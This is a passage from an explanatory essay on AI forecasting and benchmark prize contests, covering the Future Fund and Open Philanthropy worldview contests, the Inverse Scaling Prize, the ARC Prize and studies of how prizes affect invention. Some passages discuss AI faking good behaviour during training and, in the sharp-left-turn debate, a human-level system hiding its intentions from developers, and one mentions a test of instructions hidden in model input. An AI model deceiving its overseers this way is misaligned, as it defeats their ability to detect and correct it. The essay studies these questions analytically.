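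Nobody can check a forecast about 2043 until 2043, so the fund could not pay entrants for being right, but it could pay them straight away for changing the judge's beliefs. Only the judge knew whether his beliefs had changed. An entrant could not have proved that Beckstead's estimate had fallen to 10 per cent if he said it was still 12, and a funder who has spent millions on a cause has reasons not to admit that it was a mistake. Beckstead raised this worry himself. As a safeguard, the forecasting company Good Judgment would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term predictions, who could recommend prizes for entries the fund had passed over. However, if the panel recommended such an entry for one of the largest prizes, the fund guaranteed the entrant only $200,000.

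### What it took to move the estimate

A probability of 20 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 4. If evidence is *k* times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2043 as in one where it does not, it multiplies those odds by *k*. An entry needed a *k* of about 3.3 to raise the estimate to 45 per cent and 12 to raise it to 75 per cent. To lower the estimate to 10 per cent, it needed evidence 2.25 times as likely in a world without AGI by 2043, and to lower it to 3 per cent, evidence about 8 times as likely.

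But *k* depends on who is reading. Suppose an economist's essay deserves a factor of 2.25, but Beckstead is only half convinced and gives it 1.5. His estimate falls from 20 to 14 per cent and misses the threshold. If he then reads an equally good essay and also gives it 1.5, his estimate reaches 10 per cent. Under the rules, the fund could split a prize between entries that had triggered it together, or pay something for a smaller shift, but it did not have to do either.

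An entry could also be right and win none of the main prizes. If 20 per cent was the best estimate anyone could make in 2022, an entry that showed this flawlessly would not have changed Beckstead's estimate. He admitted that the rule encouraged disagreement and noted that people who shared his views could still win the $200,000 prize for a standard reference. One reader of his announcement pointed out that an author with good evidence on both sides would do best to present only one side.

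This reader wanted the fund to pay in proportion to how far each entry changed its view. Another replied that small shifts are worth much less than they seem. Suppose a funder splits its budget equally between preparing for early AGI and late AGI, and an argument raises the chance of early AGI from 50 to 51 per cent. The funder moves 1 per cent of its budget, and that money does about 1 per cent more good. An argument that raises the chance to 60 per cent moves ten times as much money, and each dollar moved gains about ten times as much, so the argument is worth roughly a hundred times as much. This is a good reason to pay far more for large shifts, but not a reason to pay nothing for a shift just short of a threshold.

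The rule also left out arguments that should have mattered a great deal. Someone who persuaded the fund that AI was dangerous but that its grants could not reduce the danger would have completely changed its spending without changing any of its three probabilities.

Several possible entrants said they didn't know what Beckstead's estimates depended on. One noted that the economists Ben Jones and Dietrich Vollrath had already judged explosive economic growth very unlikely when they reviewed a report on it that Beckstead cited, and that this had no visible effect on the people relying on the report. The fund did not promise to read every entry. It would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones, which made the contest harder for outsiders, who were the most likely to hold a different view.

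The Future Fund's staff resigned when FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay any prizes. An entrant who writes as porby had already finished an essay. In the discussion of Schukraft (2022), *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, porby said that the essay would almost certainly not have existed without a financial incentive, and that the time spent on it would otherwise have gone to work unrelated to AI. Porby also had a grant for part-time safety research and still did all of that research. This is unusually clear testimony that a prize caused some work, though the sponsor never paid the prize. Porby also noticed that a later prize gave entrants a reason to hide ideas until the deadline so that they would look newer, but published ideas before then anyway.

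### Open Philanthropy's version

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) launched its AI Worldviews Contest in March 2023 and accepted anything published since the Future Fund's announcement. The contest's two questions were how likely AGI was by 2043 and, if AGI arrived by 2070, how likely it was that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe.

The judges were anonymous staff, so that entrants could not write for one person's opinions. Open Philanthropy did publish the range of their estimates, which ran from about 10 to 45 per cent on the first question and from about 5 to 50 per cent on the second. Two thirds of an entry's mark depended on how far it changed a judge's beliefs and one third on how well it clarified the concepts involved. An essay could score by changing the shape of a judge's uncertainty without changing the central estimate, or by showing what further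 research would be useful. The contest had no thresholds, and the best six essays would win whether or not the judges' estimates moved. Entrants therefore knew that the money would be awarded, which had not been certain for the Future Fund's largest prizes.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who later criticised Thornley's shutdown theorems, asked for judges from outside Open Philanthropy because he thought the organisation's views on AI were strong and unusual. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, shared the concern about groupthink, but answered that the purpose was to update the staff's thinking, which an outsider could not represent. The argument that followed was about whether the contest should look for arguments that Open Philanthropy found compelling or arguments that *were* compelling. A funder who wants to spend its own money better can reasonably choose the first. But if the staff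 share a mistake, they are also likely to overlook the merits of an essay that would correct it, and anonymity does not prevent this.

The contest drew 135 submissions. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) named the six winners in September.

| Prize | Winner | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
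| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no guide to whether AI will suddenly escape control |
| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI is very unlikely to fake good behaviour during training by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events give a starting estimate of the risk |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential threat |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Taking uncertainty seriously makes low-risk futures more likely than they appear |

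Bates's entry set off the most technical dispute, because its headline figure depended on how people's estimates were averaged. If nine people put a risk at 1 per cent and one person puts it at 90 per cent, the ordinary average is 9.9 per cent, but multiplying their odds together and taking the tenth root gives about 2 per cent. Bates used the second method. A critic argued that the headline figure should have been the ordinary average, which for Bates's data was 9.7 per cent. Another reader defended Bates's method, which has a good record in forecasting, but thought Bates had erred earlier by treating the steps towards a catastrophe as independent.

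### Do interest rates predict AGI?

The essay by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish uses a standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule,

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), *g* is the growth rate of the economy, and *σ* is how much people want to spread their spending evenly over time. The remaining term, *ρ*, is how much they discount the future, partly because they might not live to see it.

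People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so less money is available to lend and borrowers must offer higher rates. With *σ* at 1 and *ρ* at 1 per cent, growth of 2 per cent a year implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent. If AI raised growth to 30 per cent, the rate would be 31 per cent. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to *ρ* and so to the interest rate. Expecting either outcome from AI therefore pushes rates up, which makes interest rates more informative than the share prices of AI companies, since those would rise only if things went well.

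But real rates were low. The American 30-year rate ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and Britain sold a 50-year bond in 2021 at −2.4 per cent. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is probably decades away or the markets are badly wrong, in which case investors could make a fortune by betting on higher rates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used similar evidence less cautiously, calling a one-year real rate of 1.2 per cent "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years.

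Zvi Mowshowitz, who had helped to run the AI Alignment Prize, published a rebuttal at the time. He and others thought the essay showed only that markets were not considering transformative AI at all, which they regarded as obvious. On this view, low interest rates reflect inattention rather than a considered forecast. The bet is also unattractive to an investor who expects AGI soon, because by the time it pays off they will be either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters. Such an investor does better to spend more now, but no individual can spend enough to move an economy's interest rate. One reader doubted that expecting AGI would raise rates, since people who expect longer lives, or fear being left behind by the very rich, might save more.

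Mowshowitz said in the Open Philanthropy discussion that he had not thought to enter his rebuttal, and that he regretted this after the essay it rebutted won. A contest meant to change minds should attract both essays and rebuttals to them.

By late 2026, neither half of the essay's conclusion had been clearly confirmed. AI has advanced far faster than most people expected in 2022, and investors who bet on this did very well, which suggests that markets had underrated AI. But growth has not reached 30 per cent a year, and the essay was about growth on that scale rather than what AI can do in mathematics or programming. The three winners turned the essay into an academic paper, which other economists now cite, for example in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025).

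### Evolution and the sharp left turn

Pope was answering a 2022 argument by Nate Soares, later a judge in the AI Alignment Awards. Human abilities grew enormously in a short time by evolutionary standards, and people began to want things, such as contraception, that natural selection had never favoured. Soares feared that AI might make a similar leap, a "sharp left turn", after which methods for keeping it aligned would stop working.

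Pope thinks the human leap had a cause that does not apply to AI. For most of evolutionary history, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. Once humans could teach their children, they began to accumulate knowledge that every earlier species had lost with each generation, so a jump was to be expected. AI developers already spend most of their computing power on learning and keep the results, so there is no comparable waste left to eliminate all at once. Pope also considered two other ways AI might improve suddenly, and argued that developers could manage both.

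The main reply was that, whatever the size of the jump, a system at about human level can think about how its developers are trying to control it and can deceive them. Even a small, gradual improvement at that point might be enough if the system spent a few hours reading about psychology and computer security and worked out how to hide its intentions. Pope answered that the essay had considered systems at or above human level. The critic maintained that the essay had assumed alignment methods would keep working on those systems, which was the point in dispute.

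AI systems have since passed human experts in parts of mathematics, and alignment methods have not failed all at once. This is weak evidence for Pope's view, because the critics were worried about systems that could hide a failure, and they would roughly expect a period without an obvious disaster first.

### Whether anyone changed their mind

Readers asked how far the judges' estimates had moved, but Schukraft gave no figures and did not link any change in grants to the contest. Schukraft said that Open Philanthropy had no single view on these questions and that other staff might have picked other winners. According to the announcement, the judges sometimes rewarded an essay for arguing clearly for a conclusion they rejected. This is sensible, but it fits the criterion of clarity, worth a third of the marks, better than that of changing beliefs, worth two thirds.

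The winners were also more sceptical of AI risk than the judges. Schukraft thought this unsurprising because the contest sought challenges to Open Philanthropy's worldview. But a judge who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent may be overestimating or underestimating it, and some entries argued for more urgency, such as Marius Hobbhahn's case for expecting AGI sooner. Open Philanthropy did not guarantee a prize for each side, as the Berlin Academy had in 1780. One reader was upset that the funder seemed to be relaxing just as the problem had become urgent.

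Two years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), accusing the funder of letting overly long timelines control its grants. In the discussion he said the contest had predictably given all its money to critics who argued for longer timelines and lower risk, when in reality timelines were shorter and the risk was higher. Another participant doubted that this revealed much about the funder, saying that it had not seemed excited by the entries and probably would not have run the contest if FTX had not started one.

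Yudkowsky's point about the pattern is fair, but nobody yet knows how likely a catastrophe is, so only part of his criticism can be tested. The best test involves the largest single award, $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, which, like Kummer, had not entered. Its 2022 tournament asked superforecasters and specialists to predict existential risks and try to persuade each other. Schukraft called the results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview", and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research. The superforecasters expected slower progress and less danger than Open Philanthropy's staff did. They predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, a large underestimate. A prize for changing a funder's beliefs can reward a challenge that deserves attention even if it is wrong.

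At least two of the winners kept working on these questions. Cohen revised his essay with Marcus Hutter, who had shared a top award in the AI Alignment Prize. Halperin became an assistant professor of economics at the University of Virginia. He was still studying what markets imply about AI when he appeared on the Future of Life Institute's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025).

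## Contests that scored a measurable stand-in: the Inverse Scaling Prize and the ARC Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 to 2023 paid for tests on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. On six of the eleven winning tests, even larger models began to do better again. The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, has offered money since 2024 for programs that solve visual puzzles, because its organisers thought this would take new ideas about intelligence. Four teams passed its target in 2026, and some of that year's highest-ranked entries ran general-purpose language models.

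Both contests replaced a vague question with a score. The score only stands in for what the sponsor wants to know, whereas the sponsor of a theorem prize wants the proof itself. The organisers of the AI Alignment Awards thought their own problems were still too vague for precise criteria.

### Tests that larger models fail

A language model learns by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. Its predictions improve steadily as developers add parameters, text and computing power, and it usually gets better at other tasks too. But predicting what people write is different from giving a correct answer or following an instruction. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe the contest they ran to find tasks on which better prediction makes a model perform worse. The organisers included Ethan Perez, who later shared an AI Alignment Award, and Sam Bowman, who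 commented on the judging of those awards.

Entrants had to send at least 300 questions with correct answers, graphs of how GPT-3 models of different sizes did on them, and an explanation of why the task mattered. The organisers offered one grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. The awards depended on the strength of the effect, which a computer could measure, and the importance of the task, which the organisers had to judge.

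The organisers also guarded against two ways of getting a good score without finding real inverse scaling. An entrant might pick questions that happened to confuse GPT-3, so the organisers ran the entries on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind. An entrant might also supply wrong answers, and larger models would almost certainly do worse on, for example, a true-or-false quiz with the labels swapped. The organisers therefore had paid workers answer a sample of each winning test, and the workers agreed with the entrants' answers at least 98 per cent of the time.

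One winning task, Resisting Correction, came from Joe Cavanagh, Andrew Gritsevskiy and Derik Kauffman. The prompt contains an instruction to repeat the input, followed by examples of sentences repeated exactly. The last sentence contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and the model has to choose which of the two words comes next. The correct answer is "prios", because the instruction was to copy.

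The score, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A model that gives "prios" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11 on this question, and one that gives it 0.4 has a loss of about 0.92. Small models usually copied the mistake, while larger ones corrected it more often. The larger models had probably learned the patterns of normal sentences so well that the instruction did not override them. This would matter if a user gave a model up-to-date information that contradicted what it had learned in training.

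McKenzie and colleagues suggest three other causes. A model may imitate reasoning errors common in its training text. It may do an easier task that resembles the real one, for example by ignoring the word "not" in a question. Correct examples may also mislead it. In a task about bets, every example shows a good bet that won or a bad bet that lost. The final question describes a bet whose result was due to luck, and larger models more often judged it by the result.

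### Eleven third prizes, and a reversal

The contest drew 50 submissions in its first round and 49 in its second. First-round entrants received reviews and results from more models, and could revise their work and enter again. The organisers awarded eleven third prizes, one more than planned, but no second or grand prize because no submission met the criteria. They paid $55,000 out of a possible $250,000. The winners, one of whom used the name "The Floating Droid", became co-authors of the paper.

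Later results supported the organisers' caution. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven tasks fell as models grew, then rose once they were large enough. Putting a single worked example in the prompt turned every downward trend into a flat or U-shaped one. On another winning task, which tests whether instructions hidden in the input can trick a model, performance first improved with size and then got worse.

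The Inverse Scaling Prize set out to show that training models to predict text teaches them some undesirable behaviors, and that more of the same training makes those behaviors worse. Later results support only the more modest claim that a trend among small models, whether improving or worsening, may not continue in larger ones. Other researchers found this quickly because they had the winning questions and could test any new model on them. Nobody could run such a test on the winning essays from contests like the Future Fund's or Open Philanthropy's.

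*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea to recent models that can vary how long they reason before answering. It presents tasks on which more reasoning makes these models less accurate, and it cites the prize's datasets as evidence that a model can use its extra capacity for misleading shortcuts.

### An ARC-AGI puzzle

In 2019, AI researcher François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a test of it should contain only problems that nobody can prepare for. He published a first attempt at such a test, a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1.

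Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right in one of two attempts. In one published puzzle, each red square gains a yellow square at each of its four corners, each blue square gains an orange one on each of its four sides, and other colours stay as they are. Every puzzle has a different rule. None requires language or facts about the world, only ideas that small children have, such as objects and counting. Two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent.

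Computers did much worse. GPT-3 scored zero, and the best program in a 2020 competition reached 20 per cent by trying huge numbers of simple rules. Four years later the record was only 33 per cent. Chollet and Mike Knoop, who co-founded the ARC Prize, concluded that progress towards artificial general intelligence had stalled because everyone was building larger versions of the same kind of model. According to ARC Prize (2024), they started the contest to test whether new ideas were needed.

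### The 85 per cent target

The ARC Prize runs on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. In 2024 it offered $600,000 to the first team to solve 85 per cent of 100 hidden puzzles. Programs had twelve hours on one graphics processor and no internet access, so entrants could not use commercial models such as GPT-4. Winners had to publish their code.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. The ARChitects won with 53.5 per cent. MindsAI scored 55.5 per cent but gave up its chance of a prize by keeping its code secret. The next year's rules required teams to publish their code before they learned their official score.

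Two methods did best. In test-time training, the solver trains a language model a little more on each puzzle's examples, and on altered copies of them, before the model answers. No solver that predicted answers directly without this step scored above 11 per cent. In program synthesis, a language model writes many small programs, and the solver keeps those that turn the first grid of each example into the second. Ryan Greenblatt scored about 42 per cent on a separate leaderboard by having GPT-4o write thousands of programs for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues estimated that about 100 million programs per puzzle would reach 85 per cent, at a cost of several million dollars.

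They also argued that five months of scrutiny without anyone solving the puzzles, despite a large prize, was "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". But this was evidence only about solutions that were cheap to run, worked offline and were made public. By the end of that December, Chollet and Knoop were writing about a breakthrough on the puzzles by OpenAI's o3 model.

For 2025 the organisers raised the grand prize to $700,000 and introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle. At least two ordinary people had solved each puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,455 teams and 15,154 entries. A team called NVARC achieved the best score, 24 per cent, spending about 20 cents per puzzle.

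### The paper prizes and a tiny network

A score cannot show whether an entry contains a new idea, so the organisers also gave prizes for papers. Under the rules for ARC Prize (2025), judges gave each paper up to five points on each of six qualities: accuracy, generality, contribution to solving the puzzles, explanation of why the method works, completeness and novelty. The accuracy mark was based on the entry's puzzle score, which therefore counted for at most five of the 30 points. The organisers had the final say over every prize and kept the judges' marks private, so entrants could not check a paper's rejection, although they could check their place on the leaderboard.

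The paper contest drew 90 entries in 2025, up from 47. Its first prize of $50,000, twice what NVARC received for the top score, went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model. This network has seven million parameters, compared with billions in commercial language models, and is trained on puzzles without prior training on text.

Most networks work out an answer in one pass. The Tiny Recursive Model drafts an answer and keeps revising it. It holds three things in memory: the puzzle *x*, its current answer *y*, and a set of numbers *z* that work like notes on a scratch pad. The same small network *f* first improves the notes several times,

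*z* ← *f*(*x*, *y*, *z*)

and then uses them to improve the answer,

*y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).

The model repeats the whole cycle up to 16 times, so it can correct earlier mistakes. Reusing one network allows many steps of calculation with few parameters, which leaves less room to memorise the training puzzles. The model solved 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

The revision may matter less than it seems. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small, conventional network from scratch in an hour and a half and got almost the same results as the Tiny Recursive Model, including 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Both networks train on the test puzzles' examples, which may explain much of their success. Still, the judges had picked out an idea that other people used, since NVARC's winning program included parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model, according to ARC Prize's analysis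 of the results (2025).

### General models overtake the contest

While contest entries were reaching 24 per cent, general models outside the contest were already scoring higher. In late 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for $2.20 per puzzle. The start-up Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 per cent by adding a program that made it check and revise its answers, which raised the cost from 81 cents to about $31 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq scored 75 per cent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2 that December. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

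These systems ran on large data centres, whereas a contest entry in 2025 had about $50 worth of computing for the whole set of puzzles. The 2026 results allow a fairer comparison. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent, using a system that still ran offline and whose code was published, and received roughly $450,000 for scores and papers. The organisers had decided beforehand that this would be the last year for ARC-AGI-2, and they promised the main award to the best entry even if nobody reached the target (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026).

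A team that scored close to the 85 per cent line might have landed on the other side of it with different puzzles, because the hidden set has only 120. A program that solves 85 per cent of such puzzles in the long run could easily score anywhere from 79 to 91 per cent on this set. Chen's score is high enough that luck hardly matters.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one leading entry. The entry used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, about 25,000 times as many as the Tiny Recursive Model. Much of the effort went into shrinking the model to fit on the contest's four processors. Several copies then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another step reviewed their solutions. The entry scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices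 rather than any one component.

Less conventional entries did well for their size but were not competitive. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program by Case and Danger that uses no neural network. It looks for the shortest set of rules that describes a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with NVARC's program, it reached 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard, which would have won in 2025 but was 60 points behind Chen in 2026.

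### Did the contest's ideas reach the general models?

The organisers believe the contest helped change the direction of AI research. In its 2024 results, ARC Prize described a "massive vibe shift" away from just building larger models, "in part catalyzed by ARC Prize". Its examples were DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. Chollet and colleagues also predicted that every leading system would adopt program synthesis or a similar search method within one to two years. In 2025 the organisers said that the year's best entries relied on repeated improvement, which they called a "refinement loop", and that commercial models did too when they checked and corrected their own reasoning.

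The dates do not fit the first part of this claim. The contest opened on 11 June 2024. DeepMind published AlphaProof in July, and OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September, two months before the contest closed. Both companies must have begun the work before they could have learned anything from the entries. The refinement loop is also a very broad idea. If it covers noticing a mistake and trying again, it covers much of what programmers and mathematicians have always done, and a company didn't need a contest to think of it.

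The main methods used in the contest predate it. In 2019 Chollet suggested using neural networks to guide a search for programs, and in 2023 Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman of MindsAI were using test-time training on the puzzles. The prize gave other people a reason to copy these methods and publish working versions.

By 2026 much of the influence ran the other way, from general AI models and tools to contest entries. Frieder's entry ran on a general language model and Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. Tufa Labs, a start-up that had made the puzzles a priority by 2024, won a mid-year award for ARC-AGI-3, the newest version of the test. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team credited its gains to better underlying models and the use of images, and found that its hand-built tools made the results worse.

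The puzzles did reach the general models. When the organisers tested Gemini 3, they gave it grids of plain numbers and did not mention the contest or any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, as in the contest's colour code, so its training data almost certainly included many such puzzles. Four leading companies also began to report their scores on the test, which gave them a reason to improve at it. The contest therefore influenced what companies worked towards, but this does not show that they used the entrants' ideas. The companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to rule that out.

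### What a score gains and loses

Because the ARC Prize ranked entries by score, people whom a panel might have ignored could compete and see how they were doing. Winners had to publish their code, so each year's entrants could start from the previous year's best program. NVARC built on the ARChitects' method, and the ARChitects returned in 2025 with a new design and finished second. MindsAI and Guillermo Barbadillo also placed in the top five that year after strong results in 2024. The AI Alignment Prize lost its entrants within a year, but the ARC Prize grew to 8,466 teams and 708 papers in 2026. Larger prizes and a second set of puzzles explain some of that growth, and AI coding tools probably explain more.

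The drawback is that a measure can stop working once people pursue it, as Scott Garrabrant described in the post that won the first AI Alignment Prize. The designers of ARC-AGI-1 wanted to test the ability to handle new problems, but the 2020 entrants had together solved 49 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying out rules mechanically. By the end of 2024, about 10,000 entries had also been scored on the same 100 puzzles, and each score revealed a little about their contents. From 2025 the organisers scored entries on a separate set during the contest and used the final set only once.

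ARC-AGI-3 has a different weakness, which is that its scores reflect the software used to run a model as well as the model's intelligence. Its puzzles are small video games with no instructions, so a program has to discover the goal by playing. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history as a game went on. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100 per cent with software adapted to it and 70.3 per cent with the standard software. The lower score is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with the right software could expect.

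High scores on ARC-AGI-2 did not require the kind of new idea the organisers had hoped for, as they had partly conceded in advance. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize judged that reaching 85 per cent accuracy was now mainly an engineering problem, and that only solving the puzzles efficiently still required new ideas. The grand prize continued to reward accuracy within a fixed budget, so a team could win by fitting a large model into that budget.

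The organisers respond to each of these problems by replacing the test. Chollet thinks general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can make a test that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, beating a test is progress towards the answer, but no single test can settle the question the contest began with. The $700,000 grand prize for a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed, although Tufa Labs won that part of the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent. The organisers plan to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a solver to invent an idea, not just apply a known one. Until now they have left the judges of the paper prize to assess that ability.

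## What statistical studies say about prizes, entrants and judges

The best evidence that an inducement prize can cause invention comes from the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which in 1855 began to rotate its prizes on a three-year cycle, from implements for tillage and drainage, to machines for growing and harvesting crops, to machines for preparing crops and cattle food. Because the Society fixed the order in advance, it could not direct its prizes to whichever machines inventors were already improving fastest. If patents for harvesting machines rose in the years when those machines were scheduled for prizes, the prizes were a likely cause.

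Few studies offer such a good comparison. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (2022), the Rethink Priorities researchers Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird found only this one study on whether inducement prizes increase inventive output. They left out most of the evidence in an older review, *The impact of innovation inducement prizes* (2013), because they thought its quality was comparatively low.

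### Farm machinery and patents

*Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 98 shows held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England between 1839 and 1939, at which 15,032 inventions competed for 1,986 awards. The Society announced most prizes a year ahead and tested many of the entries on working farms. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a sheaf-binding machine because no entry worked well enough. They awarded it a year later to an improved machine by the American Cyrus McCormick.

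Prizes attracted entrants. Doubling the prize money for a type of machine went with 7 per cent more entrants, and each extra medal with 12 per cent more. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same went with 23 per cent more entrants, but a higher average value went with no increase. A typical cash prize covered about a third of the price of a single machine, so few people can have entered mainly for the money. Winners could also advertise that the Society had approved their product.

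The evidence for an effect on invention is weaker. Brunt and colleagues found no statistically significant link between prizes and patents over the whole century, but they did find one for 1856 to 1872, when the rotation was in force. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8 per cent more patents in its category and a gold medal with 12 to 16 per cent more, while doubling the cash was associated with an increase of less than 1 per cent. Inventors who never entered also patented more in the prize categories, perhaps because they learned from the announcements which machines farmers wanted.

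A result that appears in only one period deserves some suspicion, though the researchers had a good reason to single this one out. Because of the rotation, inventors also knew when their turn was coming and could hold back a patent until then, which would exaggerate the effect, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers also checked whether inventors had switched from one type of machine to another. In 2011 they found no significant sign of this, but in another version of the abstract, from *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), they accept that switching explains part of the increase.

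The finding about medals is encouraging for sponsors of conceptual contests, who can seldom offer enough money to cover an entrant's time. But the Society's medal was valuable because farmers trusted the field trials the Society ran, and a panel that relies on its own opinion has to earn that trust another way.

### Research topics after a prize

Much larger data exist for recognition prizes. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes and 11,539 research topics on which the winners had worked. They matched each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown at nearly the same rate in each of the ten years before the prize. They then compared the two groups for ten years afterwards, using

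Δ = ln *Y* − ln *Ỹ*

where *Y* is the figure for the prizewinning topic (the number of papers, for example) and *Ỹ* is the average for its five matches. The proportional gap is *e*^Δ − 1. For papers, Δ reached 0.335 after ten years, so the prizewinning topics were producing about 40 per cent more. They also had 33 per cent more citations and 37 per cent more newcomers, and they kept 55 per cent more of the researchers already working on them.

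Prizes may not have caused all of this growth, and Jin and colleagues call the link non-causal. Their matching removes differences in past growth, but a prize committee that reads the latest papers may see that a topic is about to take off and give its prize just before growth that was coming anyway. Four in ten of the prizewinning topics did not outgrow their matches. The researchers counted every topic on which a winner had published at least ten papers, so some of the topics may have had little to do with the prize.

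More research money does not seem to be the explanation. Among 2,853 of the topics with grants from the US National Institutes of Health, funding stayed about the same after the prize.

This study is the closest thing to evidence on retroactive prizes such as those of the Corrigibility Research Fund. Like the awards it covers, these prizes reward finished work, so they do not need a success criterion that outsiders can check. In the online discussion of *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a co-author of the review suggested that attention to a topic can reveal problems nobody had thought of, which is much of what a sponsor of conceptual work wants. However, the study covers awards well known enough to have Wikipedia entries, such as the Wolf Prize, and a few thousand dollars from a new fund may not have the same effect.

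Attention to a winner can also mean less attention for others. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study by Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart of scientists who won prestigious appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Other researchers working on similar subjects were cited less afterwards. But in the most neglected subjects, they were cited more. Most of the problems in alignment contests are probably in similarly neglected subjects.

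### What entrants did afterwards

Researchers who entered a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, went on to collaborate more than similar researchers who stayed out. This finding comes from Sigurdson's 2021 doctoral thesis, as summarised by Kudymowa and colleagues. Sigurdson followed more than 1,600 scientists and estimated the race's effect by subtracting the change in collaboration among non-entrants from the change among entrants. For example, if entrants had gone from 10 co-authors a year to 17 and non-entrants from 10 to 13, the estimated effect would be 4 extra co-authors a year.

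The actual figure was also about 4 more co-authors a year for entrants, 31 per cent above the 12.8 a year that the others had over the following decade. Entrants also published about two more papers a year and worked with people from a wider range of disciplines. They had not met most of their new co-authors through the race.

Researchers chose whether to enter, and those who joined a large team project may have been about to collaborate more anyway. Sigurdson repeated the comparison using only the non-entrants who most resembled entrants, then again without the most successful teams, and got broadly similar results. These checks make that explanation less likely but cannot rule it out.

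Sigurdson also looked at older robotics papers that entrants had cited in a special issue of a journal. After the race, citations of these papers rose 18 per cent more than those of comparable papers, or 36 per cent more counting only journal articles, though the margins of error are very large. Sigurdson thinks a contest can pick out good ideas because everyone can see which approach performs best. Anyone can see whether a driverless car finishes the course, but this explanation would not apply to a contest judged by a panel. The effect on collaboration may not carry over either, since a vehicle needs a team, whereas one person could enter the AI Alignment Awards with 500 words.

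### Keeping people in a series of contests

An experiment by Hofstetter and colleagues, also in the review, is more relevant to contests for ideas. They invited the same people to two contests in a row. Half competed for a single prize, and the other half for the same amount of money shared among the best 20. The single prize produced better ideas in the first contest, but only 37 per cent of that group returned for the second, compared with 50 per cent of the group with shared prizes. In the second contest, the group with shared prizes produced the better ideas. People who had won nothing in the first contest made less effort in the second.

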